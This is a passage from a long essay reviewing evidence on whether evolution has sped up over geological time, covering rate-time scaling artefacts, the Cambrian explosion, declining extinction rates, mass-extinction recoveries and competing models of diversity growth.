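| 100,000 years | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 million years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 million years | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

The lineage seems to evolve about 900 times faster over 1,000 years than over 10 million, though its rate never changes. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in these collections, because researchers plot the size of each change regardless of its direction.

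O'Meara and Beaulieu turned this into a model with three parts, where t is the length of the interval:

rate = h/t + mt + b

Here h/t is the contribution of the error, b is a constant rate of evolution, and m lets the rate rise or fall steadily with the length of the interval. The first term has the same form as Korotayev's formula for milestones, except that the length of the interval replaces the time remaining.

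O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted the model to five published datasets: Gingerich's rates, the body sizes collected by Uyeda and colleagues, changes in mitochondrial DNA, rates of species formation in family trees, and recent extinctions. In all five, the best fit had a positive h, and h/t made up much of the rate over short intervals. As a control, they simulated 25,000 error-free family trees in which lineages always split at the same rate. Fitting the model to these trees correctly gave a roughly constant rate. For the body sizes, b was 0.059 darwins, close to the average of 0.061 for Haldane's horned dinosaurs. They are less confident in m, because the method sometimes produced trends from noisy simulated data that had none.

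Their main test goes back to an idea of the statistician Karl Pearson, who imagined an imp mixing up the bones of many skeletons. If one divided the lengths of a thigh bone and a shin bone from different animals by the length of the same upper-arm bone, the two ratios would still correlate. O'Meara and Beaulieu separated each rate into an amount of change and a time, reassigned the amounts to the times at random, and calculated new rates. One summer's change in water fleas might then be divided by the 98 million years between *Coelophysis*, an early dinosaur, and *Tyrannosaurus*. They did this 100 times for each dataset, fitted the model to the shuffled rates and checked how well the fitted model predicted the real ones.

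For the 5,886 body-size comparisons, the model explained 86.9% of the variation in the rates when fitted to the real data and an average of 85.6% when fitted to shuffled data. Shuffling erases any history of speeding up or slowing down, so the fitted curve must contain very little information about it. Mitochondrial DNA was a partial exception, because fits to its shuffled data were clearly worse at predicting the real rates.

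The test shows that the amount of change hardly depends on the time available. Real changes that reverse, such as beaks getting larger in dry years and smaller in wet ones, would give the same result even with perfect measurements. O'Meara and Beaulieu found that rates measured over the same length of time vary widely, with a standard deviation that is typically 59% of the average, but they acknowledge that this figure doesn't separate errors from natural variation.

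### What biology may contribute

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular source of error. If the amount of change grows with time t as tᵃ, the rate is tᵃ/t = tᵃ⁻¹, which is a line with slope a − 1 on log-log axes.

| How change builds up as the interval gets longer | a | Slope of rate against interval |
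|---|---|---|
| It doesn't build up (errors, or fluctuation within limits) | 0 | −1 |
| Random walk | ½ | −½ |
| Steady change in one direction | 1 | 0 |
| Ever faster change in one direction | above 1 | positive |

A negative slope is therefore almost unavoidable. Even a lineage that evolves by a random walk at a constant rate has one.

De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six datasets. For vertebrate body size the slope was −1.02, meaning that change hardly builds up over most of the range. They also looked at changes within a single generation, mainly in harvested fish. These changes can't be evolution from one generation to the next, yet their slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1. They recommend plotting the amount of change against time, which avoids dividing by time.

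Uyeda and colleagues found in 2011 that body size fluctuates within limits on short timescales, but that differences between lineages grow over 1 to 360 million years. When De Lisle and Svensson divided the body-size data into three ranges, the slope for the longest intervals was −0.23, which means that change grows as about t⁰·⁷⁷, faster than in a random walk. Thomas Hansen, a coauthor of the 2011 study, proposed in 2024 that the slope should be near 0 over short intervals, −1 over intermediate ones and −½ over long ones, but De Lisle and Svensson measured −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23.

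Harmon and colleagues think biology explains at least part of the scaling, and describe several ways it could. Selection may keep a trait close to its best value, so that it fluctuates quickly but shows little net change over time. Change may also come in bursts, and the rate measured over a short interval that happens to contain one is very high.

DNA comparisons over short time spans include mutations that selection or chance will later remove. Suppose two members of the same species differ at 0.5% of sites. If their descendants become separate species, this old variation adds 0.25 changes per site per million years to a rate measured 10,000 years after the split, but only 0.00025 to one measured after 10 million years. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in measured DNA rates over longer time spans comes from such mutations and how much from errors in sequences and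 dates.

All these processes would have worked the same way 100 million years ago, so even a biological explanation of the scaling does not imply that evolution has accelerated. A fair test has to compare intervals of equal length from different periods. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention a recent study of bird extinctions that compared 100-year windows and did not find that the rate is highest today.

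### Why young groups seem to diversify faster

A different bias affects estimates of how fast groups form new species. *The scaling of diversification rates with age is likely explained by sampling bias* (Louca, Henao-Diaz and Pennell, 2022) analysed family trees of 714 named groups of animals, plants and fungi. Groups 10 million years old had estimated rates roughly four to eight times as high as those of groups 100 million years old, depending on the method.

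This is probably because researchers study only groups with enough species to analyse, in this case at least 20. If slow lineages split at a rate of 0.1 per million years and fast ones at 0.3, with no extinction, a slow lineage has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of having at least 20 species after 10 million years, compared with 38% for a fast one. After 100 million years, nearly all lineages of both kinds have at least 20. A sample of young groups therefore consists almost entirely of fast ones, while a sample of old groups contains both.

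Louca and colleagues simulated 10,000 trees, each with constant rates of speciation and extinction, and discarded the smallest. Among those left, the young trees had rates about seven times as high as the old ones, much like the real groups. Louca and colleagues don't rule out a true acceleration but doubt that it matters much. They point out that any old group consists of young ones, so a complete sample of young groups should on average have the same present-day rate as the old groups they belong to. In *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, Reijenga and Close (2025) attribute the same pattern in fossils to uneven and incomplete sampling.

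### Slow change among early microbes

Precambrian fossils provide better evidence that the pace of evolution has risen. *Disparate Rates, Differing Fates* (Schopf, 1995) compared fossils of cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, with living species. Of 143 types of thread-like fossils from the Proterozoic, 37% were essentially indistinguishable in form from living species, as were 25% of 120 spherical types. One two-billion-year-old fossil matches a living genus in shape, pattern of cell division and habitat.

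Organisms with simple shapes can change internally without looking different. Schopf calls this the "Volkswagen syndrome", after the car that kept its body while the machinery inside it changed. He doubts that it is the main explanation, since the fossil organisms lived in much the same places as their modern counterparts. These cyanobacteria also kept their shapes through the Phanerozoic, so their slow evolution was not limited to the distant past. The average pace of evolution may have risen because faster-evolving kinds of organism appeared, without the old ones speeding up.

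Knoll (1995), in *Proterozoic and Early Cambrian Protists*, made the classic case that evolution sped up. Knoll studied 33 collections of acritarchs, microscopic fossils with organic walls, mostly of single-celled organisms with nuclei. The collections date from 1,700 to 520 million years ago. Knoll concluded that species appeared and disappeared about ten times faster after a transition near 1,000 million years ago, and that the rates rose tenfold again in the Early Cambrian.

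The intervals in this analysis shrink from 300 million years at the start to as little as 3 million in the Cambrian, which could exaggerate the increase. Grouping Knoll's counts into comparable neighbouring windows gives a more cautious estimate.

| Millions of years ago | Length (million years) | New species | New species per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400–1,000 | 400 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 1,000–600 | 400 | 41 | 0.10 |
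| 600–575 | 25 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 575–545 | 30 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 545–520 (Early Cambrian) | 25 | 102 | 4.1 |

New species appeared about six times as often in the second long window as in the first. The Early Cambrian had a little over twice as many new species as the 25 million years after the last great Proterozoic ice age, and a lull separates the two. (Geologists have since moved the start of the Cambrian to 539 million years ago, so the exact rates are out of date.)

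Unequal intervals can't explain everything. Knoll counted eight species from between 1,400 and 1,200 million years ago, and at least four of them lasted all 200 million years. Acritarchs that appeared at the height of the Cambrian burst lasted 7.7 million years on average, and with that average almost no species would survive for 200 million. But the early acritarchs were mostly smooth spheres, so a succession of different species could look like a single long-lived one.

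Knoll wrote that tempo "increased episodically" and suggested that animals caused the Cambrian increase by eating the plankton, stirring up the seabed and altering the nutrient supply. The higher turnover then persisted without rising much further. Species of diatoms and planktonic foraminifera, two groups of plankton whose fossils come mostly from the last 100 million years, also last 7 to 8 million years on average. If Korotayev's formula applied to them, they would have turned over at least five times as fast as the Cambrian acritarchs.

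### The Cambrian explosion

Researchers disagree about why the main animal groups, such as arthropods and molluscs, first appear as fossils around the start of the Cambrian. Evolution may have sped up then, or animals may just have begun to leave more fossils. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, October 2026) estimated rates of evolution directly. The Ediacaran, which lasted from about 635 to 539 million years ago, is the last period before the Cambrian.

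One study used 203 genes from 66 species, nearly all of them animals, and 2,232 anatomical features, most of them scored as present or absent. It estimated the rate of change on each branch of a family tree that other researchers had already dated, and compared it with the average. The genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, reaching 2.1 times the average on the branch leading to animals with a left and a right side. Anatomy changed fastest at the end of the Ediacaran and the very beginning of the Cambrian. Features related to development and reproduction sped up earliest, before those related to feeding and movement. The genetic and anatomical rates were almost unrelated across branches, with differences in one accounting for only 7% of the variation in the other.

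Because errors in dating cause errors in estimated rates, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other timescales. One puts the origin of animals well before the Ediacaran, and the other puts it only about 565 million years ago. The peak in anatomical change stayed close to the Ediacaran–Cambrian boundary in every case. The peak in genetic change was less stable and moved into the early Cambrian when the later origin was used.

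Both rates fall after their peaks, but Guo and colleagues have "no confidence" in that decline. Their tree includes only enough species to connect the major groups, so most of its branching points lie between 600 and 500 million years ago. The later branches are long, so they average fast periods with slow ones and hide repeated changes, which is another form of rate-time scaling. The peak may also be exaggerated, because rates that are too low on the later branches make the early ones look faster by comparison, and because some early branches are short enough for errors to matter. However, one of the highest anatomical rates is on the long branch leading to all animals, where errors should matter less.

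Even on the most compressed timescale, the fastest rates were generally only about ten times the background level. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the novelty arose over tens of millions of years, largely before the Cambrian, and that the spread of species and ways of life came later. They cite a study of trilobites in which rates had already fallen close to their later level by about 521 million years ago. So the clearest acceleration in animal evolution was temporary and happened more than half a billion years ago.

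### Early bursts and long waits

Many biologists expect other groups to follow the same course on a smaller scale. A group that reaches an empty island or evolves a new way of feeding has many opportunities at first and fewer as its descendants take them up. Its anatomy should therefore change fastest early on, a pattern called an early burst.

Fossil studies often find early bursts, but studies of living species rarely do (Puttick 2018, *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution in extant clades*). Puttick looked for bursts confined to parts of larger family trees, using the body sizes of mammals, birds, and lizards and snakes, and found mixed results. Family trees of living species leave out extinct relatives, which may have had the most unusual early forms. *From Dinosaurs to Modern Bird Diversity* (2014) suggests that bursts are also hard to find because the usual tests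 often miss them and the best-known examples are young. Darwin's finches and the cichlid fishes of two African lakes are about 2.3 million years old, while the groups in a large survey that found few bursts averaged 24 million years.

Change also comes in pulses at other times in a group's history. TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution* describes a study of 66 vertebrate groups containing almost 10,000 species. Models with sudden jumps fitted best in about a third of the groups, and the jumps came roughly once every 10 million years. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* (2020) summarises a consistent pattern in body size, with rapid change for a handful of generations, then more than a million years of slow change, then a burst. Sea scorpions, an extinct group of marine arthropods, evolved giant size repeatedly and abruptly, and *Convergent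 evolution of giant size in eurypterids* (2024) finds no link to oxygen levels or temperature.

Some apparent bursts come from the choice of scale. One study reported that body size in the crocodile lineage had evolved at varying speeds, but its analysis used sizes that had not been converted to logarithms. *Reconstructed evolutionary patterns for crocodile-line archosaurs demonstrate impact of failure to log-transform* (2022) repeated the analysis with logarithms, and a constant rate (score −470.7) fitted better than a varying one (−477.2, where higher is better).

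Bursts could still add up to a long-term acceleration if they became larger or more frequent, but the evidence suggests that the larger ones came earlier. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017), the burst of new body plans around the start of the Cambrian was far larger than the burst of mammals after the dinosaurs died out, which was far larger than that of stickleback fishes in coastal lakes. Part of this ranking is unavoidable, because sticklebacks that reached a lake a few thousand years ago have not had time to become as different as a mollusc and an arthropod, but it gives no sign that bursts have grown. The record of anatomy therefore fits irregular bursts and one lasting increase in tempo, between the microbial Proterozoic and the Cambrian, better than it fits a steady rise. The record is too coarse to exclude a modest speed-up since then, but it would probably show a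 hundredfold one.

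## Have species multiplied and replaced one another ever faster?

Evolution could also have accelerated without any speed-up in anatomy or DNA, if species appeared, spread and replaced one another ever faster. The computer scientist Peter Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, predicted that accelerating evolution would have left three signs in the fossil record:

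- Life spread into previously sterile territory at an accelerating rate.
- Life recovered ever faster from catastrophes such as mass extinctions and ice ages.
- Species lasted for ever shorter times, because newer species outcompeted them sooner.

Turney expected acceleration because populations in a simple computer simulation became better at evolving. He chose signs that don't require counting innovations, because such counts depend on judgements of importance and favour the recent past, which has left better records. There is far more evidence about lifetimes than about the other two signs.

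### Genera last longer than they used to

If lifetimes had become shorter, extinction rates would have risen. But in *Mass Extinctions in the Marine Fossil Record* (1982), David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that the background extinction rate, which leaves out mass extinctions, appeared to have declined since the Cambrian among the fossil families in their compilation. They noted that this fits the expectation that fitness improves over evolutionary time. Turney also started from the idea of improvement but concluded that extinction rates would rise, because he was thinking of better competitors rather than hardier survivors.

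*Dynamics of Origination and Extinction in the Marine Fossil Record* (Alroy 2008) repeated the analysis with 18,541 genera of marine invertebrates from more than 42,000 fossil collections. Alroy divided the Phanerozoic into 48 intervals averaging 11 million years and drew collections from each up to the same quota of specimens, so that intervals would not look richer just because they were better studied. Extinction and origination rates both declined. The table shows the values on his fitted trend lines, with lifetimes calculated from the extinction rates.

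| | 475 million years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction rate per 11 million years | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Share of genera lost in 11 million years | 43% | 20% |
| Origination rate per 11 million years | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Average lifetime of a genus | 19 million years | 50 million years |

Korotayev's formula for milestones implies that evolution sped up almost fiftyfold between 475 and 10 million years ago. Over the same period, the trend line for extinction fell by about 60% and the trend line for origination by about half. Individual intervals often lie well above or below these lines, typically by a factor of up to 1.8 for extinction, but the decline is still statistically clear.

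Other studies also find a slowdown. Kröger, Franeck and Rasmussen (2019), in *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, report that one measure of genus life expectancy rose from 5 million years in the late Cambrian to over 10 million in the Ordovician and Silurian, the next two periods. *Unveiling the underlying drivers of Phanerozoic marine diversification* estimates sampling rates together with extinction rates and still finds a general decline in extinction. *Diversity Dynamics of Silurian–Early Carboniferous Land Plants in South China* reports that speciation and extinction rates among the region's land plants were highest early in the Devonian and lower later in that period.

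The decline may follow Korotayev's curve in reverse. *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record* fits the running total of extinctions with a logarithm of time. If the total is a ln t + b, where a and b are constants, the rate is a/t, which falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, whereas the rate in Korotayev's formula rises in inverse proportion to the time remaining. This fit also calls for caution, because a running total smooths out large swings between intervals.

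### Why turnover fell

Part of the decline in the older data comes from how paleontologists recorded extinctions. Sepkoski's lists gave only the first and last known appearance of each group. An extinct genus seems to die out at its last known fossil, often well before it really did. A genus that is still alive has a range that runs to the present, however rare its fossils are. Extinction therefore looks too low near the present, an effect paleontologists call the Pull of the Recent.

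Alroy avoids this by counting only genera that collectors actually found in successive intervals. Suppose they found 100 genera in both of two successive intervals, and 60 of these again in the third. If collectors find 75% of the genera alive at any time, about 60/0.75 = 80 must have survived. The extinction rate is then ln(100/80), or 0.22. The decline is much less steep with this method than in Sepkoski's data, but it doesn't disappear. Alroy also combined short geological stages to make the intervals similar in length, and their lengths show no trend. *Forty years later* supports the corrected rates. It compares two very different correction methods, applied to separate databases, and finds strikingly similar extinction rates.

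A harder objection is that Turney's prediction was about species, but these rates are for genera and families. A genus survives until its last species dies out. Using older estimates of species numbers, Alroy calculated that an average genus contained 2 or 3 species in the Cambrian, Ordovician and Silurian, 5.4 in the Cretaceous and 7.8 in the Cenozoic. If each species independently has a 70% chance of dying out in some interval, a genus of two species has a 49% chance of disappearing, and a genus of eight has only a 6% chance. Alroy thinks this difference could easily explain the whole trend. In that case, genera would have become longer-lived while species lasted as long as before.

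The little evidence we have about species fits this possibility. Cambrian plankton species lasted about as long as more recent ones, though the two groups were different kinds of organism.

Another explanation is that groups with high turnover died out and groups with low turnover remained. *Volatility and the Phanerozoic decline of background extinction intensity* (Gilinsky, 1994) examined orders, which are groups of related families. Orders that gained new families quickly also tended to lose them quickly, so their size fluctuated more and was more likely to reach zero. New orders with equally high turnover rarely replaced them.

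This effect can be strong. For example, if an order has ten families, and new families appear at the same rate as old ones disappear, the order has a 39% chance of dying out within 200 million years at a rate of 5% per million years, but only a 2% chance at a rate of 1%. Because orders with high rates die out more often, the average extinction rate across the surviving orders falls over time, even though no order has changed its rate.

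Stanley (2007), in *An Analysis of the History of Marine Animal Diversity*, describes mass extinctions as a ratchet that strengthens this process. They hit groups with high background extinction rates hardest, and because these groups also produce new genera quickly, each mass extinction lowers the average rates of both extinction and origination. Stanley finds that major groups largely kept their characteristic rates from the Paleozoic into later eras, which suggests the slowdown came mainly from changes in which groups were present.

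Turnover did not decline smoothly in every group. *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* compares bivalves, such as clams and mussels, with brachiopods, which also have two-part shells but belong to a different branch of animals. Turnover fell in both groups during the early and middle Paleozoic. After the Jurassic, brachiopod rates were almost flat, while bivalve rates became much more volatile.

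### The law of constant extinction

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a group's risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has already existed. He based this law of constant extinction on the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. If the risk per million years is always μ, the share of groups that survive to age a is

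S(a) = e^(−μa)

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is a straight line. The line would flatten with age if older groups survived better, and steepen if they survived worse.

Van Valen explained the law with his Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each species improves, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites, so none gains a lasting advantage. Species can therefore keep adapting without becoming longer-lived or shorter-lived. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) tested the law on mammal species of the last 66 million years and found nearly straight survival curves with similar slopes in the six largest orders.

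Under Van Valen's law, a group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age, but the risk can differ between eras. If every genus faced a 5% risk per million years in one era and a 2% risk in another, the law would hold in both, though average lifetimes would be 20 million years in the first and 50 million in the second. The law is therefore compatible with the Phanerozoic decline.

Researchers still dispute whether the law holds. Extinction risk seems to fall with age in many marine genera but rises with age in some plankton. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, considers it unclear whether young species generally face a higher risk, and adds that a higher risk would be compatible with the Red Queen hypothesis.

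Older genera can have a lower average extinction risk even if no genus improves, because fragile genera die out sooner than hardy ones. Suppose half of all new genera have an extinction risk of 20% per million years and the rest a risk of 2%. The average risk is 11% at first. After ten million years, only 14% of the survivors are fragile, and the average risk is below 5%.

Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, built a model on this idea. They gave each simulated genus a fixed "toughness", took the numbers of new and lost genera in each interval from Sepkoski's data, and had each extinction remove the genera with the lowest combination of toughness and luck. With one adjustable parameter, the amount of luck, the model accounted for 64% of the variation in survival by age across 84 extinction events. More than half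 of the simulated extinctions were due to bad luck.

Tikhonov and colleagues then let genera in their model become tougher or weaker over time, which barely improved the fit. The model takes the number of extinctions from the fossil record, so it can't explain why that number fell. But it weakens the case for Raup and Sepkoski's suggestion that lineages become better at surviving, because the older genera's advantage doesn't require any such improvement.

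### Recovery from mass extinctions

Turney's prediction about recovery can be tested against only five major extinctions, which differed in size, cause and duration. The end-Permian extinction 252 million years ago was the largest. In Alroy's data, it removed 81% of marine genera, compared with 53% for the extinction that ended the Cretaceous 66 million years ago.

A larger loss takes longer to make up, even if life diversifies just as fast afterwards. If a share f of genera disappears and the rest multiply exponentially at rate r, the time to return to the old level is

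T = −ln(1 − f) / r

With these losses and the same r, recovery from the end-Permian extinction would take 2.2 times as long as recovery from the end-Cretaceous one. A shorter recovery after the later event therefore does not by itself show acceleration.

Estimates of recovery time after the end-Permian extinction also differ widely depending on what counts as recovery. Most times in the table are measured to the start of the named epoch.

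| What had recovered | When | Years after the extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A diverse local community at Guiyang in China | Early Triassic | 1 million |
| Global diversity, corrected for sampling | Middle Triassic | 5 million |
| Ecosystems more generally | Middle Triassic | about 10 million |
| A stable set of marine animals worldwide | Early Jurassic | about 50 million |
| Global diversity, uncorrected | Middle Jurassic | about 77 million |

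The two figures for global diversity come from *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*, which attributes the difference between them to uneven sampling. Chen and Benton proposed the ten-million-year figure in a review summarised by the University of Bristol. They put the long recovery down to the severity of the crisis and the harsh conditions that persisted afterwards. *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record* dates full recovery to the Early Jurassic, when the network of genera that lived together became stable again.

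In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen say that two decades earlier, researchers believed life took perhaps five million years to begin recovering. They consider the recovery shown by the Guiyang fossils, which include fish, molluscs and arthropods, almost as fast as the one after the Cretaceous.

Local evidence from the end-Cretaceous extinction is similar. *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction* finds that offshore communities in Patagonia regained their diversity within half a million years, whereas those on the US Gulf Coast took up to 2.7 million. Communities close to the Patagonian shore had still not fully recovered by the end of the Danian, more than four million years after the extinction. In some comparisons, therefore, recovery times differ as much between places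 after a single extinction as they do between the two extinctions.

There is some evidence for Turney's prediction. *Timing and periodicity of Phanerozoic marine biodiversity and environmental change* reports that diversity rebounded faster after the last three great extinctions than after the first two, in the Ordovician and Devonian. After those two, it stayed subdued for about 60 million years. This finding is based on spectral power, which measures how strongly a curve fluctuates on a given timescale and is only an indirect guide to recovery. The Devonian crisis also lasted about 13 million years and resulted mainly from low speciation, so it isn't clear when recovery should have begun.

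Alroy's genus counts don't show recovery times shortening steadily. Diversity recovered fully within a single interval of about 11 million years after both the Ordovician extinction, 445 million years ago, and the Cretaceous one, so the earliest and latest recoveries were about equally fast at this resolution. He also found that high extinction led to high origination in the next interval both before and after the end-Permian extinction, although the two halves of the record were too short for a firm test.

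### Spread into new habitats

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether life colonised sterile territory faster over time. A test would need to compare similar empty places from different eras, such as new volcanic islands, but most old islands have eroded or sunk. The supply of sterile territory also shrinks as life spreads, which could slow colonisation even if organisms became better at it.

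The closest evidence concerns new ways of life. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* counts ecological modes, which are combinations of traits such as where an animal lives and how it moves and feeds. Throughout the Paleozoic, marine animals had fewer modes than a model with a constant rate of innovation predicts. The number approached the predicted range after the end-Permian extinction and has stayed within it since the recovery from the end-Cretaceous extinction.

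This late catching-up gives Turney's idea some support. However, new modes appeared fastest in the Early Ordovician, more than 470 million years ago. According to the study, mass extinctions sped up later exploration, and bursts after disasters are different from a steady improvement in the ability to colonise.

### Three models of growing diversity

Diversity can grow at an accelerating rate even as turnover falls, because its growth depends on the difference between origination and extinction. If N is the number of genera, λ the origination rate and μ the extinction rate, then dN/dt = (λ − μ)N. Researchers have proposed three ways in which λ − μ changes as diversity rises.

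| Model | Equation | λ − μ as diversity rises | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Sepkoski) | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) | falls to zero | species compete for a limited number of places |
| Exponential (Benton) | dN/dt = rN | stays constant | each lineage can produce more, and new ways of life keep opening up |
| Hyperbolic (Markov and Korotayev) | dN/dt = kN² | rises in proportion to N | diverse communities are more complex and stable, so genera last longer |

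Sepkoski modelled the diversity of marine animals the way ecologists model the growth of a population in a limited habitat. As niches fill up, new species are less likely to establish themselves and existing ones are more likely to die out. His family counts rose quickly in the early Paleozoic and then levelled off, like a logistic curve. But they rose again in the Cretaceous and Cenozoic, which a single ceiling K can't explain. Sepkoski therefore combined three "evolutionary faunas", groups of animals with different growth rates and ceilings, which replaced one another as the dominant forms.

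Michael Benton, a British paleontologist, argued in 1995 that diversity had grown exponentially and without a ceiling. Stanley agrees, and objects to the logistic model for several reasons. Counts of genera fluctuate more than counts of families, and they generally rise quickly during the Paleozoic except when mass extinctions reduce them. The animals that dominated the Paleozoic did not diversify more slowly when total diversity was high. A fixed ceiling is also hard to reconcile with ecosystems that kept changing, and predators and disturbance limit the numbers of most marine species more than competition does.

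In 2007 the Russian biologist Alexander Markov and Korotayev proposed that marine diversity followed a hyperbola, similar to the one Korotayev uses for human population. In the population model, more people produce more inventions, which support more people. Markov and Korotayev suggested a comparable feedback between the number of genera and the complexity of their communities. Their theory and Turney's are both about acceleration, but their mechanism relies on genera lasting longer as diversity rises. It therefore fits the fall in extinction rates but contradicts Turney's third prediction.

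Stanley's analysis counts against hyperbolic growth in diversity. The animals that dominate modern seas added genera slowly during the Paleozoic and much faster later, but Stanley finds that their background rate of proportional increase stayed the same throughout. Hyperbolic growth requires that rate to rise. If diversity grew exponentially, only the number of genera added per million years would have risen.

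### Why young rocks look richer

All three models depend heavily on the Cretaceous and Cenozoic, when the curves differ most and the fossil record is least comparable with that of earlier periods. Younger rocks are more abundant and often softer, which makes fossils easier to extract, and more of the animals in them have living relatives that help specialists identify them.

The Pull of the Recent also inflates diversity counts for later intervals. Paleontologists who work from first and last appearances count a genus as present in every interval between the two, even without fossils from that interval. A living genus's range always extends to the present, so a single old fossil is enough for it to be counted in every later interval.

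Suppose two genera each live through the same five intervals, with a 30% chance of leaving a known fossil in any one of them. The first then dies out, while the second is still alive today. The first counts as present in the third interval if it has a fossil from that interval, or fossils from both before and after it, which gives it a 48% chance of being counted. Because the second is alive today, it needs only one fossil from the first three intervals, which gives it a 66% chance. If all genera in one period were like the first and all genera in a later period were like the second, the later period would appear 36% richer even if true diversity were the same.

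Alroy's quotas and counting method are meant to remove these distortions. He concludes that sampling and the Pull of the Recent produced the apparent exponential rise late in the Phanerozoic. Stanley disagrees, because most late Cenozoic genera belong to groups that had already been diversifying for tens of millions of years. *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction* takes a middle position and treats a peak in the late Mesozoic and Cenozoic as a robust feature of the record. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the rise.

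Species counts from local communities offer a partial check, because they don't depend on extending the range of a genus to the present. Hofmann, Tietje and Aberhan (2018), in *Diversity partitioning in Phanerozoic benthic marine communities*, studied seabed animals in 340 geological formations, which are bodies of rock laid down under fairly uniform conditions. For each formation, they repeatedly drew 20 fossil collections at random and counted the species in each collection and in all 20 together. Apart from peaks in the Silurian and Permian, neither count showed a pronounced trend until the middle of the Cretaceous, but both rose from the late Cretaceous on.

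Formations with more species overall also had more species per collection, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and the relationship showed no sign of levelling off. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that if there is a limit to how many species a local community can hold, these communities never reached it. They suggest that species divided resources more finely as diversity rose, helped by the spread of predators and burrowing animals. Their draws equalise the number of collections but not the number of specimens in each, so some of the late rise could still reflect collections from young rocks containing more specimens.

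### Is there a ceiling?

The strongest evidence for limits is that extinction tended to be high after diversity rose above its long-term trend. After removing the long-term trends from his data, Alroy found a rank correlation of 0.44 between diversity in one interval and extinction in the next. His fitted relationship predicts an extinction rate of 0.38 per interval at typical diversity, 0.13 at half that level and 0.014 at a tenth of it. This feedback would pull diversity back toward an equilibrium, but Alroy stresses that the equilibrium moves over time. The finding therefore counts more clearly against unconstrained growth than against a long-term rise.

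Cermeño, García-Comas and colleagues (2022), in *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots*, simulated diversity region by region. They combined a model of moving continents with estimates of sea temperature and food supply. These estimates determined how fast each region diversified, from 0.1% to 3.5% per million years. They then imposed the mass extinctions recorded in three fossil curves. Diversity grew exponentially in one version of the model, while another capped it at levels low enough that regions filled up.

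Both versions produced similar ups and downs in diversity, because mass extinctions and the breakup of continents affected them equally. But the changes differed in size. Late Cretaceous and Neogene diversity exceeded the Paleozoic peak with exponential growth, and rarely did with low ceilings.

Cermeño and colleagues next adjusted the ceilings until the simulated curves matched the fossil ones well. In this version, most regions stayed below a quarter of their ceiling throughout the Phanerozoic, and less than 2% of the area of shallow seas over the continents ever exceeded half of its ceiling. At a quarter of its ceiling, a logistic curve still grows at 75% of its maximum proportional rate. In the simulation, the late rise came from tropical hotspots, which had a long, fairly undisturbed time to develop between the end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions. When the researchers left out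 the Late Devonian extinction, diversity before the end of the Permian was two to three times as high.

These results depend on the fossil curves used to set the ceilings. If sampling inflates the late rise, a model with lower ceilings could fit the true history better. Raising the ceilings above a certain height also made little difference to the fit with two of the three extinction patterns, so the simulation can't show exactly where the limits are.

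Balembois, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic*, reached a different conclusion with a model in which diversity at one time does not depend on earlier diversity. They placed 100,000 virtual niches, each suited to a range of conditions, in 109 simulated climates about five million years apart. A niche produced more than one species if it existed in separate areas, since isolated populations gradually diverge. For each climate, the model calculated how many species the shallow seas could support, leaving out mass extinctions.

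The result correlated at 0.73 with an index based on five fossil curves. It reproduced the rise in the Ordovician, the low point in the Triassic and the increase through the Jurassic and Cretaceous. When Balembois and colleagues left out the formation of species in separate areas, the correlation dropped to 0.08. They infer that over many millions of years, diversity stays close to equilibrium with the environment, and that the arrangement of the continents drives most of the long-term change.

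Their model calculates an equilibrium for every date, so it can show that the fossil record is compatible with equilibrium but not that diversity actually kept up with it. The area of shallow sea around the continents alone correlates with the fossil index just as well (0.75). The simulation also levels off at the end of the Cretaceous, while the fossil index continues to rise through the Cenozoic. That difference could come from the model or from better sampling of young rocks. A temporary burst of diversification after a rise in shallow-sea area would in any case be little evidence that evolution is becoming faster in general.

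Bivalves have one of the best fossil records of any animal group, which reduces the sampling problem. *Ecological structure of diversity-dependent diversification in Phanerozoic marine bivalves* (Foote, Edie and Jablonski, 2024) analyses 3,365 genera and estimates that over 90% of bivalve genera have left at least one known fossil. The number of genera rose roughly exponentially over 500 million years. The average net rate of increase was barely above zero, but a rate of 0.7% per million years, for example, compounds to an almost thirtyfold increase over 480 million years.

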